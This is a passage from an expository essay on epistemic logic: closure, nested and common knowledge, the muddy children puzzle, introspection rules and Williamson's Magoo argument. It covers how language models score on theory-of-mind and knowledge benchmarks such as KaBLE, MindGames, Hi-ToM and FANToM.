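A closure failure counts against a model having knowledge or beliefs only if having them requires closure. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge, and only the one based on true belief requires full closure. The pragmatic definition requires closure only for relevant consequences, and only most of the time. The other three don't require it.

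Fierro and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B against some of these definitions. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model knows platypuses are mammals in the pragmatic sense of knowledge, but not in the demanding sense.

The editor's excuse doesn't work here. If three statements can't all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, so at least one statement must have a probability of two thirds or less. A better defence is that "Mammals don't lay eggs" is normally a generalisation with exceptions, like "Birds fly". Asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs would have been a fairer test.

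Other researchers look for beliefs inside the network. They train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling what the probe finds a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
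- **Coherence:** it is close to logically consistent, or to obeying the laws of probability. It survives rewording and also works for combinations such as "p and q".
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to write, so changing it changes the output.

All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, which people lack too. But they expect more than accuracy, because in their earlier work a probe that was over 80% accurate on plain statements of fact fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, since a probe could be coherent by tracking what most Westerners believe.

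In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these requirements to a range of models. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the activity the probe had identified reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

Another standard is based on behaviour. *Belief Coherence in Probabilistic Decision Making* (2026) proposes that a model's stated probabilities are a useful measure of its internal state if they give a self-consistent account of its choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for more noise. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In the medical cases, for example, a model had to estimate how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, decide whether to test for it, and accept or refuse bets on it.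 They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number put held-back answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Less capable models were harder to predict and contradicted themselves more. But Smolin and Wilder found that some of these contradictions were consistent with a single belief that the model expressed on one scale when stating a probability and on another when considering a bet. Conflicting answers may therefore come from a problem in how a model expresses a belief. All 16 questions concerned the same unknown fact, so a model could do well on them and still fail to infer what that fact implies.

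| Standard | Closure required | What a closure failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Fierro and colleagues) | All consequences of p | The model does not know p |
| Pragmatic (Fierro and colleagues) | Relevant consequences, most of the time | Little, unless relevant failures are common |
| Justification, virtue or basic knowledge (Fierro and colleagues) | None | Nothing about whether the model knows p |
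| Four requirements (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Approximate, as part of coherence | The state is less like a belief, by an amount that depends on the failure |
| Predictable behaviour (Smolin and Wilder) | None directly | Little, unless it makes the model's answers hard to predict |

The true-belief standard is too strict to be much use, since no human being could meet it. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 52% of the computer scientists agreed with the standard, but the question didn't mention closure, so their agreement isn't evidence against this. Standards that allow for degrees make more sense of the cases above. A model should lose almost no credit for missing the factors of 8,633, but it should lose a good deal for using a law of gravity in one answer and calling it false in the next.

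## Knowledge about other agents' knowledge

If one person knows that another knows something, factivity and closure imply that the first person knows it too. Suppose Mary has just walked past the library and knows that it is open, and James, who has been at home all day, knows that she knows. James can work out that the library is open, because otherwise Mary couldn't know it. This is the nested rule derived earlier, K_a K_b p → K_a p, where a is James and b is Mary. The rule relies on James knowing that whatever Mary knows is true. Suzgun and colleagues list this as a separate condition in their version of the rule, but it always holds in S4 and S5.

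Belief doesn't carry over in this way, because "Mary believes that p" doesn't imply p. To see that no other route leads to the same conclusion, we can add James to the two-world model of the pharmacy, which is shut at w1 (the actual world) and open at w2. Mary's B-arrows go from w1 to w2 and from w2 to itself. James is standing outside the pharmacy and can see whether it is open, so he has a loop at each world and no other B-arrows. Let p now be "the pharmacy is open". At w1:

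- B_b p is true, because Mary's only arrow goes to w2, where p is true.
- B_a B_b p is true, because James's only arrow leads back to w1, where Mary believes p.
- B_a p is false, because p is false at w1.

Both sets of arrows meet the conditions for KD45, so the usual rules for belief do not let us infer B_a p from B_a B_b p. The inference should fail, because if it held, nobody could think that somebody else was wrong.

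The mixed cases work as follows:

| Premise | Does it follow that p? | Does it follow that James believes p? |
|---|---|---|
| James knows that Mary knows that p | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary believes that p | No | No |
| James believes that Mary knows that p | No | Yes |
| James believes that Mary believes that p | No | No |

In the third row, James may be wrong about Mary, but if he thinks that she knows p he is committed to p himself.

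"Knows whether" is easy to confuse with "knows that". Many of us know that the hospital knows what our blood type is without knowing it ourselves. Similarly, K_a(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p) does not settle whether a knows p. Much everyday talk about other people's knowledge is of this kind, which may make the inference from "a knows that b knows that p" to "a knows that p" look more doubtful than it is.

### KaBLE's nested questions

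Three of KaBLE's templates start from the premise "James knows that Mary knows that p". The table gives the percentage of answers that Suzgun and colleagues counted as correct when p was true, with the plain question "Is it true that p?" for comparison:

| Model | Is it true that p? (no premise) | Is it true that p? (nested premise) | Does Mary know that p? | Does James know that p? (figures in the table) | Does James know that p? (figures in the text) |
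|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 95.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 35.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4 | 81.8 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 |
| Average of 15 models | 85.7 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 77.5 (possibly without the Claude models) |

The last two columns concern the same question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a perfect score in the preprint's results table and zero in its discussion. The answer key accepts both "Yes" and "Undeterminable", but the discussion counts "Undeterminable" as a failure, so Claude most likely gave that answer every time. This difference in scoring would also explain how Suzgun and colleagues can report that asking GPT-4o to think step by step improved its result on this question by 10%, which would be impossible from a starting point of 99.6%.

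By the nested rule, the answer is "Yes". According to Suzgun and colleagues, the Claude models often insisted on direct evidence that James was aware of p, but the premise is enough to answer the question. A more sympathetic reading is that the models took "know" to require a thorough understanding, which James could lack even if Mary had it. Suzgun and colleagues saw some signs of this. But that notion of knowledge would be stricter than the K of epistemic logic, and it is hard to reconcile with the models' near-perfect score on whether Mary knows p.

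The results for whether p is true are stranger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed 86.2% of the true statements with no premise and 97.8% after "I know that p", but only 35.8% after "James knows that Mary knows that p". It should have done as well as it did with no premise if it ignored the premise and checked the facts, and better if it reasoned from the premise. Since "Yes" is right on either approach, this comes closest of all KaBLE's results to showing a failure of factivity. Even so, the model might have interpreted "knows" loosely, as "is sure", and treated the premise as leaving open whether p is true.

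### Public announcements and common knowledge

So far nobody has learned anything new. Logicians represent a truthful public announcement as a change to the model: they delete every world where the announced statement is false, along with the arrows into and out of it. Everyone then reasons with the worlds that are left. (A few statements stop being true when someone announces them, and a later section deals with those.)

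Announcing an ordinary fact to a group makes it what logicians call common knowledge. If a teacher tells the class that there is no school tomorrow, every pupil knows it, every pupil knows that every pupil knows it, and so on without end. In a model, p is common knowledge at a world if p is true at every world we can reach from there by following any number of arrows, whichever agents they belong to.

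The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. Anne, Bill and Cath may each have mud on their forehead, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. The children are perfect logicians, and all of this is common knowledge.

Suppose Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. We write this world as MMC, with the letters in the order Anne, Bill, Cath. Each of the three foreheads is either muddy or clean, so there are eight possible worlds. For each child, arrows run in both directions between any two worlds that differ only in that child's own forehead.

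| What happens | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The children look at one another | None | 8 |
| The father says that at least one is muddy | CCC | 7 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Second request: Anne and Bill step forward | MCM, CMM, MMM | 1 |

At the first request, a child who saw two clean faces would know that they were the muddy one. Nobody steps forward, so at least two children must be muddy, which rules out the three worlds with only one. Anne couldn't tell MMC from CMC before, but CMC is now ruled out, so at the second request she knows that she is muddy. Bill can rule out MCC in the same way, so he knows that he is muddy too. Cath still can't tell MMC from MMM. But in MMM nobody would step forward at the second request, so when Anne and Bill do, Cath learns that she is clean.

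*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) proves by induction that if m children are muddy, they all step forward at the m-th request.

The puzzle is that the father seems to tell the children nothing new. Anne and Bill can each see that the other is muddy, and the third child can see both, so all three already knew that at least one of them was muddy. But this wasn't common knowledge. For all Anne knew, she was clean, in which case Bill would see two clean faces and think that there might be no mud at all. Anne therefore didn't know that Bill knew. In the model, her arrow leads from MMC to CMC, and Bill's leads from CMC to CCC. The announcement deletes CCC and Bill's arrow to it, so Anne now knows that Bill knows.

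Van Ditmarsch also describes a version in which the father says he will give each child the information privately, in an envelope. All three get their envelopes before the first request. If Anne and Bill are muddy, nobody ever steps forward, however often the father asks. When Bill stays put at the first request, Anne can't tell whether he saw a muddy face or hadn't opened his envelope yet. The children have the same information as before, but it isn't common knowledge.

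The solution also relies on everyone reasoning correctly. If Anne alone is muddy and fails to step forward at the first request, Bill and Cath will each wrongly conclude that they are muddy too. Real people make such mistakes, so the puzzle is an exercise in idealised logic and a poor prediction of what children would do.

### Puzzles with computed answers

A program can work out the right answer to any puzzle of this kind by building the model and deleting the worlds. If the question states the rules clearly, nobody has to judge what a sensible person would say.

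*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) was an early test of how language models reason about other agents' knowledge. A program chose two to four people, picked announcements at random, and described the situation in English with a statement to label true or false. The problems used four settings: muddy foreheads, muddy foreheads with a mirror in the room, thirst (which only the thirsty person can feel), and playing cards that some people have seen. A typical statement is that Alice can know whether Bob is muddy, or that she can know something about what Bob knows. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a logical model, computed the correct answers according to S5.

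The GPT-3 and Pythia models of the time did not consistently beat guessing, and larger models were not reliably better. On 20 problems, GPT-4 got 70% right and GPT-3.5 got 60%. With so few problems, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. Two researchers who answered 50 problems from each setting averaged 94%, and most of their mistakes came from confusing "know whether" with "know that".

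In one problem that GPT-4 got wrong, a public announcement said that not everyone's forehead was muddy, and the question was whether Robert could know whether everyone's was. He could, because he had just heard the announcement. GPT-4 repeated the announcement correctly but answered that Robert couldn't know, because he couldn't determine whether his own forehead was muddy. That reason was also wrong, because there was a mirror in the room.

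These results are now history, and the muddy children have a new problem as a test, which is that they are famous. The puzzle has been mathematical folklore since the 1950s and appears throughout the literature on epistemic logic, so a language model will have met the solution many times in training. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to find out how much this helps. They changed the puzzle in two ways:

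- **The story.** Three versions were classics, such as the muddy children and the wise men with coloured hats. Four were new, such as gymnasts who have each seen everyone's qualifying result except their own.
- **Who sees whom.** In the symmetric version, each of ten people sees the other nine. In the asymmetric version, each sees a random selection.

Gabay and colleagues tested the model on 1,400 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model played one of ten people and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about its own status. They asked only at the round when that person could first work out the answer, so "I don't know" was always wrong.

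In the symmetric version, if k people are muddy and the announcement is that at least q are, the first people to find out do so in round |k − q| + 1. For Anne and Bill, k is 2 and q is 1, which gives round 2. A model that has learned this formula can solve the puzzle without considering any worlds. The asymmetric version has no such formula, so the researchers' program had to delete worlds round by round. It started with only 56 worlds, because the announcement was always that at least eight of the ten were positive.

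The scores below are macro-F1, which combines the share of "Yes" and "No" cases a model correctly identified with how often those answers were correct when it gave them. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Classic story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Classic story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
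| Qwen 3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the symmetric version, these models performed about the same on the new stories as on the classic ones, so they had not simply memorised the muddy children story. Changing who could see whom affected their performance greatly. In the asymmetric version, GPT-5 did worse on the classic stories than on the new ones, perhaps because the familiar setting led it to give the familiar answer.

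In the asymmetric version, the right answer was "Yes" 60% of the time, so a program that always answered "Yes" would score about 0.38. GPT-5 scored lower than that on the classic stories, and GPT-5-nano scored lower on both kinds. They probably answered "I don't know" often, which would mean they missed conclusions they could have drawn. That does less harm than drawing false ones.

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match puzzles to known patterns and have limited ability to reason about knowledge from first principles. The drop fits that explanation, but the asymmetric puzzles also take much more work to solve, which could also explain it. A symmetric puzzle that needed equally long working but had no published formula would help separate the two causes.

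The prompt's format also mattered, because it asked for the answer before the explanation, which leaves no room for working unless a model reasons before it replies. Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing between "Yes" and "No" would get 50%, and Gabay and colleagues left it out of the main comparison along with four other weak performers. The score is not enough to show that such a capable model can't solve a textbook puzzle.

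### When someone misses an event

Everybody hears a public announcement, but many stories are about someone who missed what happened. For example, John puts the chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary moves it to the table while he is away. Deleting possible worlds can't represent this, because John's belief goes from true to false without his learning anything.

Dynamic epistemic logic, which deals with how information changes, handles such cases by drawing arrows between events as well as between worlds. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. An event model lists the events that may have taken place, the conditions under which each can occur, and what each changes. An agent's arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, the agent thinks f may be happening. Each world in the new model pairs an old world with an event that could occur there. An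 agent has an arrow from one pair to another exactly when the agent has an arrow from the first pair's world to the second's and an arrow from the first pair's event to the second's.

For the chocolate, we can start with one world, w, where it is in the drawer and everyone has a loop. There are two events. In e, Mary moves the chocolate to the table, and in n, nothing happens. Mary's arrow from e leads back to e, because she knows what she is doing. John's arrow from e leads to n, because he thinks that nothing is going on. From n, both have a loop. The new model has two worlds:

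- (w, e), the actual world, where the chocolate is on the table
- (w, n), where it is still in the drawer

John's arrow from (w, e) goes to (w, n), so he believes that the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary's goes from (w, e) to itself, so she believes that it is on the table. To find out what Mary thinks John thinks, we follow her arrow and then his. This takes us to (w, n), so she thinks he believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

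Wu and colleagues trained a model to check the reasoning of small language models, using a program that performs these updates. The program generated 20,000 stories and computed who believed what after every event. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, and each step was compared with the program's results to see if it was right. The checker learned from these examples to score each step. A small model then answered each test question up to 1,024 times, and the checker's scores were used to choose the final answer.

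The test, Hi-ToM, is a set of generated stories with questions of increasing depth. An order-0 question asks where an object is, an order-1 question asks where Elizabeth thinks it is, an order-2 question asks where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks it is, and so on. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 400 Hi-ToM questions to much stronger models. The table shows both sets of results as percentages. The stronger models' scores are for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

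| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.2 | 52.0 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with Wu and colleagues' checker | 85.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B with Wu and colleagues' checker | 100 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
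| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

The checker helped most where the small model was weakest. Taking the most common of the 1,024 answers did not help, so the small models must have produced correct solutions that were in the minority. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways of combining the step scores, and the checker was trained on stories of the same type as the test.

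GPT-5.4's 60% on order 2 is surprisingly low for such a strong model. Lei and colleagues raised it to 100% at every order by making the model follow a fixed procedure. For "Where does Elizabeth think Isabella thinks the melon is?", the model first works out the story as Elizabeth saw it, filling any gap with what she last believed. It then works out what Isabella saw *within Elizabeth's version* and looks up where the melon is in the result. In the main version of the method, ordinary code tracks the changes, but GPT-5.4 still got everything right when it had to do that part itself. So it could carry out every step, but didn't reliably take them in the right order without the procedure.

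Lei and colleagues also prove that beliefs constructed this way obey KD45. The introspection rules hold because working out Elizabeth's version of Elizabeth's version gives the same version. Consistency holds because a single version can't contain both a fact and its negation.

That proof also shows how little of the logic these stories use. Each version ends in one definite state, so a character always has a definite belief about where the object is. This means each character has exactly one arrow leading out of each world, and even an order-4 question only requires following four arrows in a row. The muddy children, by contrast, are undecided between several worlds, and solving their puzzle requires tracking how those possibilities shrink. We therefore can't infer from a perfect score on Hi-ToM whether a model can solve Gabay and colleagues' asymmetric puzzles.

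### Losing track of events

A model can answer a question about beliefs in a story incorrectly because it misread who was in the room, lost track of where things were, or drew the wrong conclusion about what someone believed. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to measure these errors separately with a system called PDDL-MIND. A language model translates the story into a formal list of actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling someone something. An ordinary program then carries out the actions one at a time, skips any that are impossible, and records the state of the world after each. The language model answers the question given this record.

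They tried it on two sets of questions about people's actions, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, and on FANToM, the test in which people join and leave a conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy rose with each kind of help:

| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompting | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| With the story translated into actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| With the actions also carried out by the program | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
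| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly because they read and track events unreliably, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs. The gains are too large to dismiss, but the program's record includes who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. If the question is which people know about Linda's dog, a list of everyone who heard her mention it is nearly the answer. An epistemic logician would therefore count some of what Yi and colleagues call tracking events as working out which worlds each agent considers possible.

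Their inspection of the remaining errors also shows that GPT-4o still makes mistakes when reasoning about belief. Of 40 questions on the first two tests that it got wrong even with full help, 13 had errors in the translation or the tracking. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

FANToM results also depend heavily on how answers are scored. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4 got 88% of Lei and colleagues' selection of FANToM belief questions right. The slightly newer GPT-5.5 got 67.4% in the rerun described earlier, where every answer about a scenario had to be right. Models in the rerun were better at choosing what one person believed than at listing everyone who knew something. The human score used for comparison in the rerun was 87.5%, but Yi and colleagues describe that figure as an average over single questions and add that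 people do noticeably worse on the strict score. If they are right, the gap between GPT-5.5 and people is smaller than the 20 points these scores suggest.

Small changes of wording used to make language models fail such tests. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story about a mislabelled bag and made the bag transparent, so its contents were visible. The model he tested still answered that the character would believe the label. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, in case newer models had been trained on the originals. They found that reasoning models handled the changes more consistently than other models did. They attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. This agrees with Gabay and colleagues'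 finding that a new story made little difference if the puzzle's structure stayed the same.

All the tests so far ask questions about what people know. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had models act on such knowledge instead. Two copies of a model, each with its own profession, see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose that one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "time". The expected choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt makes that common knowledge:

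- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "salt", which has something to do with both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of bread.
- If neither knows, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases, but did poorly in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Failures in the third case are weak evidence of bad reasoning, though, because the baker can see that neither "anchor" nor "time" relates to baking, and nothing she knows makes "time" the obvious choice.

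The second case is a fairer test, and in it most of the 14 models made the expected choice only 20–30% of the time. (Two players choosing at random would do so one time in 16.) Usually the informed player was at fault, picking "bread" or "salt" as if the sailor also knew both professions. This amounts to inferring K_a K_b p from K_a p, which is invalid even in S5. For example, Anne knows that Bill is muddy but not that Bill knows it.

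## Knowledge about one's own knowledge and belief

Anne can know that Bill is muddy without knowing that Bill knows it. But in S5, if Anne knows something, she also knows that she knows it. This is called positive introspection (Kp → KKp). S5 also includes negative introspection (¬Kp → K¬Kp), which means that if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't.

Suppose Zoe hears a hen in the yard but can't tell whether there is also a silent dog. Her knowledge satisfies both rules. She can't rule out two worlds, one with a dog and one without. She knows in both worlds that there is a hen, so she knows that she knows it. She doesn't know in either world that there is a dog, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

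The rules for belief have the same form. Mary believes that the pharmacy is open, so by positive introspection (Bp → BBp) she believes that she believes it. She has no opinion about whether the bakery next door is open, so she doesn't believe that it is, and by negative introspection (¬Bp → B¬Bp) she believes that she doesn't believe it. People can be wrong about their own beliefs, but these rules are still easier to accept than the ones for knowledge, because Mary's belief that the pharmacy is open depends only on her, while knowing it also requires the pharmacy to be open.

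### For and against knowing that one knows

Hintikka defended positive introspection in 1962 and clarified his argument in 1970. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, it goes roughly like this:

1. To know p, in a strong sense of "know", a person needs conclusive evidence. This means that no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p.
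2. Suppose her evidence leaves open the possibility that she doesn't know p.
3. Further inquiry could then reveal that she doesn't know it.
4. That would give her a reason to stop believing p, because people shouldn't believe what they don't know.
5. So her evidence wasn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence has to rule out that she doesn't know p, and so it lets her know that she knows.

Step 4 is too strict for everyday belief. If Mary realises that she doesn't know whether the pharmacy is open, she can still sensibly think it probably is. But Hintikka claimed the rule only for the strong sense of "know". He could therefore accept that dogs and small children know things in the everyday sense, although they have no concept of knowledge and so can't know that they know. He didn't recommend the strong sense, since evidence that nothing could overturn would put an end to inquiry. His argument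 gives little reason to expect ordinary people to obey the rule.

Some theories of knowledge make exceptions easy to find. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process. Suppose James has an excellent sense of direction but has never tested it. On this view he can know which way is north, but he may have no way of knowing that he knows.

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, set it out in detail before replying to it. Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall (about 17 metres). He can see that it isn't 3 inches tall, but he can't judge its height to the inch, and he is aware of this. So for any number i, he knows that *if he knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall either*. Otherwise his eyes would have to distinguish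 two heights that are only an inch apart. The argument then runs:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if he knows that it is not 3 inches tall, then it is not 4 inches tall.
4. By closure, he knows that it is not 4 inches tall.
5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives 5 inches, 6 inches and so on. After 663 rounds, he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

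Factivity then implies that the tree is not 666 inches tall, when in fact it is. Williamson considers positive introspection the least plausible premise and gives it up.

Suppose Magoo's estimates are good to within 50 inches, so that K-arrows run from each height to every height within 50 inches of it. If the tree is 666 inches tall, the arrows reach every height from 616 to 716, so he knows that it is at most 716 inches tall. But if it were 716 inches tall, the arrows would reach 766, and he wouldn't know that it was at most 716. For all he knows, it *is* 716, so he doesn't know that he knows it is at most 716. He does know that he knows it is at most 766. Each further "knows that" raises the limit by another 50 inches. The arrows aren't transitive, because they lead from 666 to 716 and from 716 to 766 but not from 666 to 766.

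Sharon and Spectre reply that the premise about Magoo's eyesight covers only what he can tell *just by looking*. If he measured a tree and found it was 101 inches tall, he would know that it wasn't 100, and it wouldn't follow that it wasn't 101. In the argument, he knows by looking that the tree isn't 3 inches tall, but he knows that it isn't 4 partly by inference. The premise doesn't apply to inferred knowledge, so the chain of inferences stops after one round. They consider extending the premise to whatever Magoo infers from what he sees, but call the extension artificial.

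The reply does stop the chain, although Williamson's defenders could answer that inference doesn't improve Magoo's eyesight, and everything he infers about the tree still rests on the same look. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects instead to Williamson's claim that all inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, arguing that it fails when the quantity in question is the same in all the similar cases. The dispute remains open, but the model with 50-inch arrows shows that we can give up positive introspection and still keep closure and factivity.

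*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) objects to Hintikka's system on other grounds. It argues that positive introspection and factivity together lead to absurd conclusions if agents can form sentences about themselves, such as "If Mary knows this sentence, then pigs fly". However, factivity and necessitation are enough to cause the problem, so giving up positive introspection wouldn't help. Call the sentence S. If Mary knows S, then S is true by factivity, so pigs fly. That proves "If Mary knows S, then pigs fly", which is S itself. By necessitation Mary knows S, so pigs fly.

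### Not knowing that one does not know

Negative introspection has a much simpler counterexample, which arises whenever someone is confidently wrong. Mary is sure that the pharmacy is open and thinks she knows it, but it is shut. By factivity, she doesn't know that it is open. According to the rule, she must then know that she doesn't know. But she thinks she does, so, as Robert Stalnaker points out in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, she couldn't know this without having inconsistent beliefs.

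Hintikka also rejected the rule. On his account, an arrow leads only to situations where the agent knows at least as much as she does now. An arrow can therefore lead from Mary's present situation to one where she has learned something more, but no arrow leads back, because she knows less in the present one. Reflexive arrows must be symmetric to satisfy negative introspection, and these aren't, so the rule fails.

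Computer scientists and game theorists still use the rule because they often mean something else by "knowledge". For example, if a processor's "knowledge" is whatever follows from its readings, it can't be confidently wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative introspection as natural for such hyper-rational agents, who have a complete overview of the possibilities and of their own information. In Mary's two-world model, K likewise represents what follows from her information, including that she doesn't know, rather than what she would say if we asked her.

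### How four rules make false belief impossible

We can now prove in full the earlier result that belief can collapse into knowledge. The proof needs negative introspection, the bridge rule (Kp → Bp), consistency of belief, and the principle that whoever believes p believes that they know p (Bp → BKp). Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), calls this last principle positive certainty and traces the argument to Wolfgang Lenzen's 1978 work.

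| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bp | Assumption |
| 2 | ¬Kp | Assumption that the proof will refute |
| 3 | K¬Kp | Line 2 and negative introspection |
| 4 | B¬Kp | Line 3 and the bridge rule, with ¬Kp in place of p |
| 5 | BKp | Line 1 and certainty |
| 6 | Contradiction | By consistency, nobody believes both Kp and ¬Kp |
| 7 | Kp | Line 2 must be false |
| 8 | Bp → Kp | Line 7 followed from line 1 |

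By factivity, Kp implies p, so everything that anyone believes is true. The proof doesn't use positive introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four rules blocks this result.

A test that includes false beliefs therefore can't hold models to all four rules. Suppose a tester says that Mary believes the pharmacy is open although it is shut, then asks what she knows and believes about her own knowledge. With all four rules in force, no set of answers is correct. The answers depend on which rule the tester gives up:

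| Rule given up | Does Mary know that she doesn't know it is open? | Does she believe that she doesn't know? | Does she believe that she knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection | No | No | Yes |
| Bridge rule, for statements about knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certainty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row is how most people would describe Mary, who has no doubts. For a more hesitant person, certainty is the natural rule to give up, because "I believe it's open, but I don't know" is an ordinary thing to say. Few testers would want to give up consistency, since it is hard to attribute contradictory beliefs to someone who has made one simple mistake about opening hours.

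Halpern prefers, for practical reasons, to give up certainty. But he also shows how to keep certainty by limiting the bridge rule to plain facts, which contain neither K nor B. The usual arguments for the rule are about facts like the pharmacy being open, whereas line 4 applies it to ¬Kp. His version works with Mary's two worlds. We determine what she believes by treating the worlds her beliefs admit as the only ones. She then believes that she knows the pharmacy is open, as a real person would. The drawback is that she also "knows" that she doesn't know it is open, without believing that she doesn't know. That makes some sense if knowledge is what her information settles, but it would be strange to say about a person.

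KaBLE has plenty of false beliefs but avoids this problem, because it doesn't test either introspection rule.

### Does James know that he knows?

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models with questions such as "James knows that p. Does he know that he knows it?" *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) includes eight inference patterns with expressions such as "it is certain that" and "it is possible that", but none of them puts one such expression inside another. In the puzzles Gabay and colleagues used, the question is whether a character knows their own status, not whether they know that they know it.

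The closest test is about possible worlds in general. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) gave models the same inference under two rules about the arrows, one that made it valid and one that made it invalid. One example has the form of positive introspection, inferring that if q is true at every world the arrows reach, it is also true at every world they reach in two steps. This is valid if the arrows are reflexive and transitive, but not if they are only reflexive and symmetric. The counterexample has three worlds in a row, with arrows between neighbours but not between the two ends, much like Magoo's tree at 666, 716 and 766 inches.

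Eighty pairs of questions contrasted these two kinds of arrows, and a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. A program that ignored the inference and always answered "yes" for one kind of arrow and "no" for the other would score 50%, because each kind made half of the inferences valid. Without reasoning, four of the five models scored below 8%, mostly because they gave the same answer for both kinds of arrows. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 56%, and would probably have done better if it hadn't often replied in the wrong format. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 1% to 91% when it could reason first.

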